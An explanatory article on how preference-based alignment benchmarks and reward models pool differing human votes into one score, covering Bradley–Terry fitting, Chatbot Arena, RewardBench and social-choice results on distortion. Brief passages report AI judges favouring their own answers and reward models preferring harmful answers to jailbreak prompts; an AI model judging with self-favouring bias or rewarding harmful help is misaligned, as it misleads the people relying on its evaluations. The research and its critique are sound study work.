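# Alignment benchmarks when people's preferences differ

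## How preference benchmarks turn many people's choices into one score

Alignment benchmarks test whether an AI system behaves the way people want it to. Many benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots, are based on human preferences. People, or software standing in for them, compare answers to a request, and the benchmark's designers turn those choices into a score. This method suits requests for advice, stories or explanations, which have no answer key. But people may want different things from the same request, a difficulty that arithmetic tests don't have.

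Suppose someone asks what to do on a trip to Italy, and three candidate answers suggest pizza in Naples, shopping in Milan and the history of the Colosseum. This is an open-ended prompt, meaning it has many good answers and no single correct one, and three travellers could reasonably pick three different answers. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly this example to introduce a benchmark that scores models one user at a time. The travellers have heterogeneous preferences, which means they differ over the same answers in ways that random error does not explain. The uniform-preference assumption is that one ordering holds for all users and disagreement is only error. Hardly anyone defends this assumption outright. It mostly enters through how data is handled somewhere between the vote and the published score.

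### Comparing two answers

Preference benchmarks usually collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) uses them because a large crowd could not be held to one grading rubric. One person might give an answer seven out of ten and another might give it five, but both can say which of two answers they like more.

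Later evidence supports that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. So comparisons held steady while absolute standards moved. (This is steadiness in the crowd's total. It would look the same if a fixed minority had dissented throughout.)

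Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an AI judge, a language model that rates or compares answers in place of a person. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the example of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-up turns, where GPT-4 can judge the answers. The result is often a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against a reference model.

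A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one score. According to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), developers make one by copying a language model and training the copy on labelled comparisons until it can predict which text people are likely to prefer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

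Developers use preference data to train models as well as to test them. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer and supply the training signal. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that no such check exists for whether a story is engaging. Partly for that reason, they collected more than 40,000 human-judged comparisons for the chip company NVIDIA. If the training data records Naples as the better answer about Italy, the chatbot will tend to recommend Naples to everyone, including people who would have picked Milan.

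### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from separate comparisons to a ranking, most benchmark builders use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each competitor one score, *s*, and derives the chance of winning from the difference between scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. If A's score is 1 point higher, the chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A gap of 2 points gives about 88%. The formula has no term for the person choosing, so it gives the same 73% for the food lover and the historian.

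Fitting the model means working out the scores from the votes. If A won 73 of 100 votes against B, the score gap that best fits the result is ln(73/27), almost exactly 1. With many competitors, software searches for the scores that make the full set of recorded votes most probable. Each competitor has a single score, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2 and should beat it 88% of the time.

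This method allows for disagreement but doesn't identify its source. Suppose again that 73 of 100 people vote for A. Each person might have had a 73% chance of choosing A that day, or 73 people might always choose A and the other 27 always choose B. With one vote per person, both cases produce the same data and the same fitted gap.

Reward models commonly use the same formula, but they score answers instead of competitors. In training, the penalty for each labelled pair is ln(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)). A reward model that scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one gets a penalty of 0.31, and one that scores it 1 point below gets 1.31. Training reduces these penalties across the whole dataset.

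### Leaderboards and reward-model benchmarks

The best-known leaderboard built from votes opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, run by the research organisation LMSYS. It later became LMArena and then, in late January 2026, Arena (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Who Defines "Best"?*). A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Jung and colleagues counted 135,634 such judgments on 53 models from April to July 2025. The first model won 35.8%, the second won 36.7%, and the remaining 27.5% were ties, including "both are bad" votes. Arena now reports more than 82 million votes in total and over 10 million users a month.

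LMArena chooses which models to compare, favouring pairs whose results will most reduce the uncertainty in its estimates, and then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The published code for this step, *Arena-Rank*, includes a small example that uses only three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. On votes from mid-2025, the example puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,124 points, about 45 ahead of OpenAI's o3. By the convention used in chess, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so Gemini would win about 56% of its comparisons with o3 and lose about 44%, excluding ties.

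Arena now prints a rank spread beside each rank, defined as the best and worst positions a model could hold given the confidence intervals of all the scores. More votes narrow those intervals, but the spread would not reveal a lasting split between two groups of users, however many votes came in. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into anonymous battles. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the earlier turns of the chat. It added a correcting term for each bias, based on features of the battle rather than of the voter.

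Arena also uses a reward model, trained on millions of human comparisons, in place of human voters to give a new model a provisional score, labelled AutoEval, in under an hour. For models released after April 2026, the ranking from these automatic votes had a correlation above 0.98 with the human ranking. The reward model therefore predicts the leaderboard well, but the leaderboard pools many people's votes, so this comparison does not test whether the reward model can predict what any particular person would choose.

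The other main kind of test examines the reward model itself. The standard example is RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI. Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and it gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher. Its accuracy is the share of items it gets right, so random guessing gives 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. It also added a set of prompts, called Ties, that have several right answers. For a prompt that asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score red and green close together and both well above any wrong answer. Ties makes up 102 of the 1,865 prompts but counts for a sixth of the final score.

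### Where the uniform-preference assumption enters

The builders of a benchmark can reduce disagreement before anyone votes by choosing which answers to pair. In the easiest part of RewardBench, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of its day, and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a much smaller and weaker model. Another part pairs answers rated 10 with answers rated 1. With gaps in quality this large, the label hardly depends on whose taste it reflects.

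There was a decent reason for building the test this way. Lambert and colleagues explain that reward models reach a ceiling of 60 to 70% accuracy on older sets of ordinary human preferences because the raters disagree. If 65% of people prefer one answer, a scorer that always picks the more popular answer will match 65% of the votes, and no scorer that ignores who is voting can do better. Lambert and colleagues kept some of those older sets in a separate section, at half weight, and cited noise among their reasons. Malik and colleagues went further and used answers they could check as right or wrong instead of preference labels. In the safety items, they were deliberately conservative wherever users might disagree about what a model should do. These choices cleanly test whether a reward model can recognise a bad answer, but a high score is very little evidence of how the model would judge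 pairs like Naples against the Colosseum, which were mostly left out.

The assumption can also enter when several raters' votes are combined into one label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes taking the majority vote as standard practice in training reward models. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer Naples to the Colosseum. A reward model trained on all 100 votes will settle on a score gap of about 0.4 between the two answers, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a person prefers Naples. If it sees only the label "Naples wins", the training penalty keeps falling as the gap grows past 0.4.

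HelpSteer3-Preference uses a more elaborate version of the same step. Three to five people rate each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree most, average them and round the result. For example, if five raters give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, they drop the last two ratings and average the others to get −1.67. The published label is then −2, meaning the first answer is better, although two of the five raters preferred the second, one of them strongly. If the three closest ratings span more than 2 points, Wang and colleagues discard the item, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that the raters had missed something important.

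The spread of the ratings doesn't show which of those grounds applies. Removing a rating improves the data if the rater overlooked a factual error, but it deletes a preference if the rater simply likes short answers. NVIDIA's earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), used a similar filter, and its paper acknowledges that some differences between raters come from individual preference rather than from misunderstanding the task.

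Raters often disagree about which answer is better. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref, and found that raters had favoured different answers in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. They did not count pairs where everyone was close to indifferent as disagreements.

Finally, preference benchmarks pool all users into one score, even when they keep every vote. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, object that fitting one Bradley–Terry score per model implicitly treats every comparison as coming from a generic or average person. A leaderboard that offers separate rankings for coding, images or web search, as Arena does, can still pool all users within each ranking.

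### Agreement and averages

The people who run these benchmarks recognize that preferences differ. LMArena has called human preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex", and Arena's account of AutoEval says that users value different qualities, which it lists among the problems its reward model must handle. A pooled leaderboard depends only on an average of people's choices being a useful summary despite their differences. The splits that Zhang and colleagues found are strong evidence against universal agreement, but much weaker evidence against the usefulness of an average, because an average can be useful even when few people match it.

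Chiang and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry scores can be estimated, with valid margins of error, even when the votes do not follow the formula. The scores then describe the closest fit to all the votes that is possible when models are placed on a single scale. More votes will therefore bring the estimates closer to a definite target, but this does not show that the target is worth knowing. Haghtalab and colleagues argue that once users differ enough, the fitted scores need not meaningfully represent what people want.

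The score also depends on whose choices are averaged. Arena's visitors select themselves, and Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts in the 2025 data concerned programming and software development. The weighting that Chiang and colleagues describe corrects for some pairs of models being compared more often than others, but not for which kinds of people vote or how often each person votes.

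How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. The average traveller's favourite city is of little use to someone planning a holiday in Italy. But some kind of average may be the best guide for a company that has to ship one default model to millions of people it knows nothing about.

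## The case for one ranking for everyone

The main argument for a shared ranking is that the differences between models are usually large compared with the differences between people. If so, a model that ranks well overall will suit most users, and much of the disagreement in the votes will be error that averaging removes. The practical arguments are that one person casts far too few votes to rank dozens of models, and that the people who build and buy models need a common measure of progress.

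### How often people agree

The standard figures on agreement come from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote the 80 questions of MT-Bench and collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA 13B, which was not trained as a chatbot. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 3,000 battles from Chatbot Arena. Agreement means the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a random question.

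| Judges compared | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, MT-Bench | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 85% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and a voter, Chatbot Arena | 87% | 64% |
| Two judges guessing at random | 50% | 33% |

The 81% figure excludes about a third of the human comparisons because somebody called them a tie. Quite different patterns of opinion could also produce roughly the same figure. If people split 9 to 1 on every question, two of them would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). They would agree about as often if they were unanimous on 62% of the questions and evenly split on the other 38%. The first pattern also explains how GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because a judge that always sided with the majority would match 90% of them.

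Agreement depends heavily on how much the models differ in quality. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed about 70% of the time on closely matched models and nearly 100% on the most unequal ones. Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to rejudge Arena battles, using a search engine to check facts. Two of these experts agreed 89.8% of the time when GPT-4 Turbo faced the much weaker Llama 2 13B, and 79.4% when it faced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

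Ordinary voters agreed with the experts somewhat less often, between 73% and 83% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of that shortfall to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and the disagreement between experts mostly to prompts with no correct answer, where either response could reasonably win. A shared ranking can handle voters' mistakes well, but the experts' disagreements look more like differences in preference.

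Researchers still use the 2023 figures as a reference point, for example in *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support. Newer measurements of agreement vary a lot with what people are judging. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 answers, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967, where 1 would be perfect. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed only 56% of the time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

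An AI judge can match the majority even when individuals hardly agree. In the persuasion study, the judge matched the majority verdict 72% of the time. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) has AI models play the caregiver in dementia-care conversations. An AI judge's scores for the quality of care matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs of responses. A judge that usually matches the majority can still be biased. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

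### What pooling can fix

Individual votes are often wrong, but pooling them can reduce the error. Jung and colleagues found that when LMArena voters compared a correct and an incorrect answer to a mathematics prompt, they picked the correct one 74% of the time. If each voter had a 74% chance of being right and made mistakes independently, a majority of eleven voters would be right about 96% of the time. Voters also picked a winner in 79% of battles where the prompt was only a greeting, such as "hi there", but these arbitrary choices should roughly cancel out over thousands of votes.

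It matters a great deal whether voters make their mistakes independently, because if most of them would make the same mistake, the majority vote will be wrong too. In mathematics, the voters' mistakes tended to involve complex formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes and discounts.

Voters also share a liking for long, heavily formatted answers, which more votes will not remove. Arena adjusts for it with "style control", the default view of its leaderboard since May 2025. *RSI Arena* (2026), a project that copies the method, explains that it adds terms for differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula and fits them together with the models' scores. The scores then predict how often each model would win if the two answers did not differ in style. The adjustment is the same for every voter, including people who want long answers because they use the detail.

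Pooling is also hard to avoid because each person contributes so few votes. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on 50 models, an average of fewer than three votes per user. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, and even someone who never made a mistake would need at least 215 comparisons in the worst case to put them all in order. This is a strong argument against ranking models separately from each user's own votes, but it doesn't show whether those users would have produced the same ranking.

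A shared ranking has uses that separate private rankings would not. Chen and colleagues point out that Arena's blind votes keep a model's reputation from influencing the result, and that a large and changing public judges many of the same fixed models for months. A developer can therefore check whether a new version improves on the last one. Arena also sells evaluations to enterprises, model labs and developers, so there is evidently a market for them. A developer may also want one standard for safety or honesty, whatever individual users prefer.

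### Inferring one label from unreliable raters

If disagreement is mostly error, a simple majority vote wastes information, because some raters make fewer mistakes than others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, build a training method on this idea. They assume that every pair of answers has a "latent true preference", which nobody observes directly and which raters report with varying accuracy. They call it a statistical estimator and say they do not mean to force a single objectively correct answer. The method nevertheless gives each pair one label, in four steps:

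1. Convert each rating into a vote for A, for B or for a tie.
2. Starting from provisional true labels, estimate a table for each rater showing how often they cast each vote when the true label was A, B or a tie.
3. Use those tables to work out how probable each true label is for each pair, given the votes it received.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle, then keep the most probable label. Discard the pair if that label is a tie.

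The third step uses this formula:

P(true label is *t*, given the votes) ∝ π(*t*) × C₁(*t*, *v*₁) × C₂(*t*, *v*₂) × …

Here π(*t*) is the estimated share of all pairs whose true label is *t*, and C₁(*t*, *v*₁) is the chance that rater 1 casts the vote *v*₁ when the true label is *t*. Suppose there are no ties, and A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone votes. A rater who is right 90% of the time votes for A, and two raters who are right 60% of the time vote for B. The odds for A are 0.9/0.1 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6, or 4 to 1, so the method labels A the better answer even though B won two of the three votes.

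Huang and colleagues also give contested pairs less weight in training. They score the raters' agreement, *s*, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, counting reliable raters more heavily. The weight is ½(tanh(*s*/λ) + 1), where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with *s*. An even split gets a weight of 0.5, and a unanimous pair gets 0.88 when λ is 1.

They tested the reliability method on two small chatbots, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three standard training procedures and two datasets, MultiPref and the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2. This gave twelve comparisons between training with and without the method. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, the length-adjusted win rate rose in all twelve, and eight of the increases were statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, the win rate rose in ten and fell slightly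 in two.

The gains varied in size. For Llama trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, which uses labelled pairs without a separate reward model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Qwen's rose from 73.1% to 80.1% with another procedure. When Huang and colleagues left out the inferred labels in the Llama test, the win rate was 35.8%, so most of that gain came from the labels rather than the weighting.

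These improvements are real, but they are in a pooled score, and neither benchmark measures whether outvoted people liked the new models better. The method also discards many more pairs than ordinary averaging does. The share labelled as ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2, and Huang and colleagues treat the removed pairs as noise.

A deeper problem with calling the estimates "reliability" is that they come from the votes alone, with no outside check, so a rater gets a high score largely by agreeing with other raters. Someone who always prefers short answers, in a group that likes long ones, can score as badly as someone who isn't paying attention. Telling them apart would require knowing whether each would give the same judgments again. For HelpSteer2, the scores don't even belong to identifiable people, because the dataset doesn't identify raters and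 Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a substitute.

### Separate rankings for separate tasks

Defenders of shared rankings concede that the best model can depend on the task. According to Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, people use models for diverse purposes, and the overall score doesn't show which model is best for a particular one. Arena therefore publishes category leaderboards, which apply the same ranking method to only the conversations in one category. The categories include mathematics, coding, creative writing and various languages, and since November 2025 Arena has added expert prompts and occupations.

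How models compare can depend heavily on the task. In an early test by Chiang and colleagues, with an AI judge and 30 prompts per topic, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% of the time on film recommendations. Using LMArena's 2025 data, Jung and colleagues found that the correlation between category rankings and the overall ranking was above 0.93 for server and storage questions but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The overall list would have been a poor basis for choosing a model for that work.

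Narrow categories soon run out of votes. Database queries in the language SQL make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, according to Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, and that collecting them would take around a million votes overall. Their alternative is to make the Bradley–Terry scores depend on the prompt:

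P(B beats A on prompt *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B(*z*) − s_A(*z*)))

To calculate the scores, they take a small language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number for each competing model. They then train it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models, so that the predicted chances of winning fit the recorded votes. The trained model can produce a complete leaderboard for a new prompt before any of the competing models has answered. It can also use 100 to 250 sample prompts from a category to produce a ranking close to the usual one for that category, with no new votes.

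Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 votes kept out of training. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes better than a coin flip, and the best prompt-based version beat the leaderboard by several times that margin. Much of what looks like random variation around a single ranking therefore comes from differences between prompts.

They also built a router, a system that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. It tended to send mathematics to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing to a Gemini model. In January 2025 the router reached first place on Chatbot Arena with 1,389 points, against 1,364 for the best single model it could choose. That lead corresponds to the router winning about 54% of its comparisons with that model, excluding ties. Arena has since turned the idea into a product called Max, trained on more than 5 million votes. A version of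 Max also took first place, with a score of 1,500, according to Arena's *Introducing Max*.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard largely fixes the problem of mixing SQL with horror stories, but its formula has no term for the person. If the food lover and the historian both ask what to do on a trip to Italy, they get the same leaderboard and the router sends them to the same model. The historian can get a different leaderboard by mentioning an interest in ancient Rome, because that changes the prompt. But people often leave out such details, and they may not know what they prefer until they see the answers.

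Frick and colleagues offer "personalized" leaderboards, which combine the rankings for all the prompts in someone's history. This helps a person who mostly writes SQL find a model that is good at SQL. But two people who asked the same questions get identical leaderboards, even if they voted for opposite answers every time.

Political questions show why finer categories may not be enough. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive battles about political or historical disputes in which one answer took a position and the other presented several viewpoints. The answer that took a position won 54%, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. A leaderboard restricted to these prompts would rate the two kinds of answer about equally whether voters were indifferent or firmly divided.

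## How one score can hide a divided public

The ambiguity in the votes on political answers also affects whole leaderboards. Since 2023, researchers have proved several results about what a pooled score can leave out, mostly using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

### Identical votes from different populations

Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, *a* to *f*, and two possible populations of users, called "split" and "mixed" here. Every user has a fixed ranking of the models and always votes for the one ranked higher.

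| Population | Share of users | Rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 60% | abcdef |
| Split | 40% | fedcba |
| Mixed | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model in each of the fifteen pairs wins 60% of the votes. If every pair is compared equally often, *a* wins 60% of its votes overall, *b* 56%, *c* 52%, *d* 48%, *e* 44% and *f* 40%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks them from *a* to *f* in both populations.

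Suppose each user now tries the top three models and keeps the best one. In the mixed population, everyone finds their favourite. In the split population, 60% of users do, but the other 40% try only the three models they like least, and their own favourite, *f*, is last on the leaderboard.

Closer study of the pooled votes would not distinguish the two populations. The fitted scores imply that *a* should beat *f* about 66% of the time, but it wins 60%, so an analyst could notice that the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't quite fit. However, the misfit is the same in both populations, and a million more votes from new users would also look the same in both.

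Two votes from each user would be enough to tell the populations apart, because everyone who prefers *f* to *a* also prefers *f* to *b* in the split population, while nobody does in the mixed one. But this requires knowing which votes came from the same person. A table that lists only two models and a winner, like the example published with Arena's ranking code, doesn't include that information.

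### Strength of preference

Votes also omit how much people care. Suppose 60% of travellers value the Naples answer at 0.6 and the Colosseum answer at 0.5, on a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The other 40% value Naples at 0.1 and the Colosseum at 0.9. If everyone votes for the answer they value more, Naples wins 60% of the votes. The average values point the other way:

Naples: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40

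Colosseum: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

Giving everyone the Colosseum answer would cost each person in the majority 0.1 and gain each person in the minority 0.8.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a case with higher stakes in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little reading, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

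No method of counting votes can always identify the answer that people value more on average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show in a short proof. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0, while half of users value B at 3 and half at −1. B is then better on average by 1. Now suppose instead that half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average by 1. The vote splits evenly in both cases. Any fixed method that uses only the votes must therefore rank A and B the same way both times, and it gets at least one case wrong.

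Average value may not be the right target. The calculation assumes that one traveller's 0.9 can be compared with another's 0.6, and someone who believes in majority rule could say that Naples won fairly. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. In the Pell Grant case, though, the majority's choice is hard to defend.

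### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include a voter's income or mood and the instructions given to a rater.

They proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks the alternatives by Borda count, an old and well-studied voting rule based on each alternative's average chance of beating the others. In the six-model example, the Borda counts are the overall win shares, which range from 60% down to 40%. The proof assumes unlimited votes, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a separate score for each alternative that can take any value.

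An alternative's Borda count depends on what else is in the competition. One of their examples has three alternatives, which different users value as follows:

| Alternative | Value to 60% of users | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Share of votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| *b* | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| *c* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

Here *a* has the highest average value and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But *b* beats *c* with 90%, which gives *b* the largest share of votes overall, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks *b* first. If *c* were removed, *a* would rank first.

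*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding copies of a model can also change the ranking. If the developer of *a* entered two exact copies of it, *a* would win 55% of its votes and *b* only 52.5%, so *a* would return to first place. Leaderboards are also vulnerable to strategic voting and strategic nomination of models, a weakness that *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) traces to Borda count.

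Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's departures from the average are independent across alternatives and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for each. In the table, users' values for *a* range from 0 to 10 while everyone agrees about *c*, so the distributions are far from the same. The risk of a wrong ranking is therefore greatest when a model that divides people competes with one that everybody finds acceptable. Real tastes probably break the independence condition too, since someone who likes one terse model will tend to like another, but breaking it doesn't guarantee a wrong ranking.

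They also tested hidden context on real reward models, using a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both, without marking which standard applied to each pair. They then used the models to score 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

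| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model learned a compromise that matched neither set of labels. This is good evidence that hidden context can distort a working reward model. But the hidden factor was the rating standard rather than differences in taste, and Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately strengthened the effect by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data with the opposite standard.

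As a remedy, they propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range signals that the answer may divide people, and the model can produce it without knowing who cast which vote. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the rate at which one version scored harmful answers higher fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

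### Requirements that fitted scores can break

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by axioms, meaning basic requirements that any reasonable rule should satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers A to B, the result should rank A above B.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result should be that ranking.

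The Bradley–Terry model already violates majority consistency in the example with *a*, *b* and *c*. It ranks *b* first, even though majorities put *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. Pareto optimality is less likely to be violated on a leaderboard, because each model listed there has its own score, which the fitting process can adjust freely.

Reward models don't have that freedom. They have to score answers nobody has voted on, so they calculate each score from features of the answer. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry penalty, or any of a broad family of similar penalties, can violate both axioms, even if every voter supplies a complete ranking. The reward model can therefore score B above A even when everyone prefers A.

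Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen with an example that needs only one voter. With numbers and labels filled in, it goes like this. The voter cares about accuracy ten times as much as detail, and compares three answers:

- a plain answer, which serves as the baseline
- a long answer, with 1 unit more detail and the same accuracy
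- a careful answer, with 0.05 units less detail and 0.05 more accuracy.

The voter likes the long answer best, then the careful one, then the plain one. A reward model fitted to these preferences also has one weight for detail and one for accuracy, but their combined size is limited. The long answer differs so much from the other two that the best fit puts nearly all of the weight on detail. The model then scores the careful answer below the plain one, even though the voter prefers the careful one.

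When there are several voters, their disagreement creates such a limit on its own. If the model widens the gap between two disputed answers, its penalty grows for every voter on the other side. This keeps the weights small, and a minor point that everyone agrees on can be outweighed by bigger points that they dispute.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that both axioms can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their counterexamples do become more elaborate, and the one for a polynomial of degree 10 uses 112 answers. They also found that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality in an idealized setting where the training comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all the differences are equally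 large, but majority consistency can fail even then. So a benchmark or training set can go wrong through its choice of pairs, even if every vote is accurate.

The Pareto failure may not matter much in practice, because thousands of users will rarely be unanimous about any two answers close enough to be worth comparing. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this, and mostly treat the "voters" as a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, which can easily all favour the same answer. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical.

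The axioms also conflict with the argument from strength of preference. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms, based on how many rivals each answer beats by a majority. Given the travellers' votes, any rule that satisfies both axioms must rank Naples above the Colosseum, although the Colosseum has the higher average value. Critics who agree that the Bradley–Terry model can fail therefore still disagree about what should replace it.

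### How much value a ranking can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as the ratio of the highest average value any alternative could have given users to the average value of the one a method selects. For the travellers, this is 0.66/0.40, or 1.65. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations, assuming unlimited votes.

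Their results assume that people vote somewhat at random. Each user has their own values, *u*, between 0 and 1, and votes according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(A) − u(B)))

The number β sets how reliably votes follow values. Some randomness helps, because people who barely prefer Naples will often vote for the Colosseum. With β at 10, the majority picks Naples only 73% of the time while the minority almost always picks the Colosseum, so the Colosseum wins 56% of the votes and the pooled result is right. With β at 20, the majority picks Naples 88% of the time and Naples wins with 53%. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that if voters are perfectly reliable, their votes contain no information about strength of preference.

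Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes one comparison and there are many alternatives, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

Some methods achieve this limit by choosing at random among several alternatives, with carefully set probabilities. A Bradley–Terry ranking does not achieve it, though its distortion is at most the square of the limit. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the best possible.

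| β | Chance of picking the better of two answers 0.1 apart | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for a Bradley–Terry ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25 |
| 20 | 88% | 10.0 | 100 |

The proof of the limit uses a population whose votes don't show which model is best. For β = 5, suppose about 2.5% of users value one special model at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special model at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The small group's strong preference exactly offsets everyone else's weak one. Every pair of models therefore splits the vote evenly, even though the special model has 2.5 times the average value of any other.

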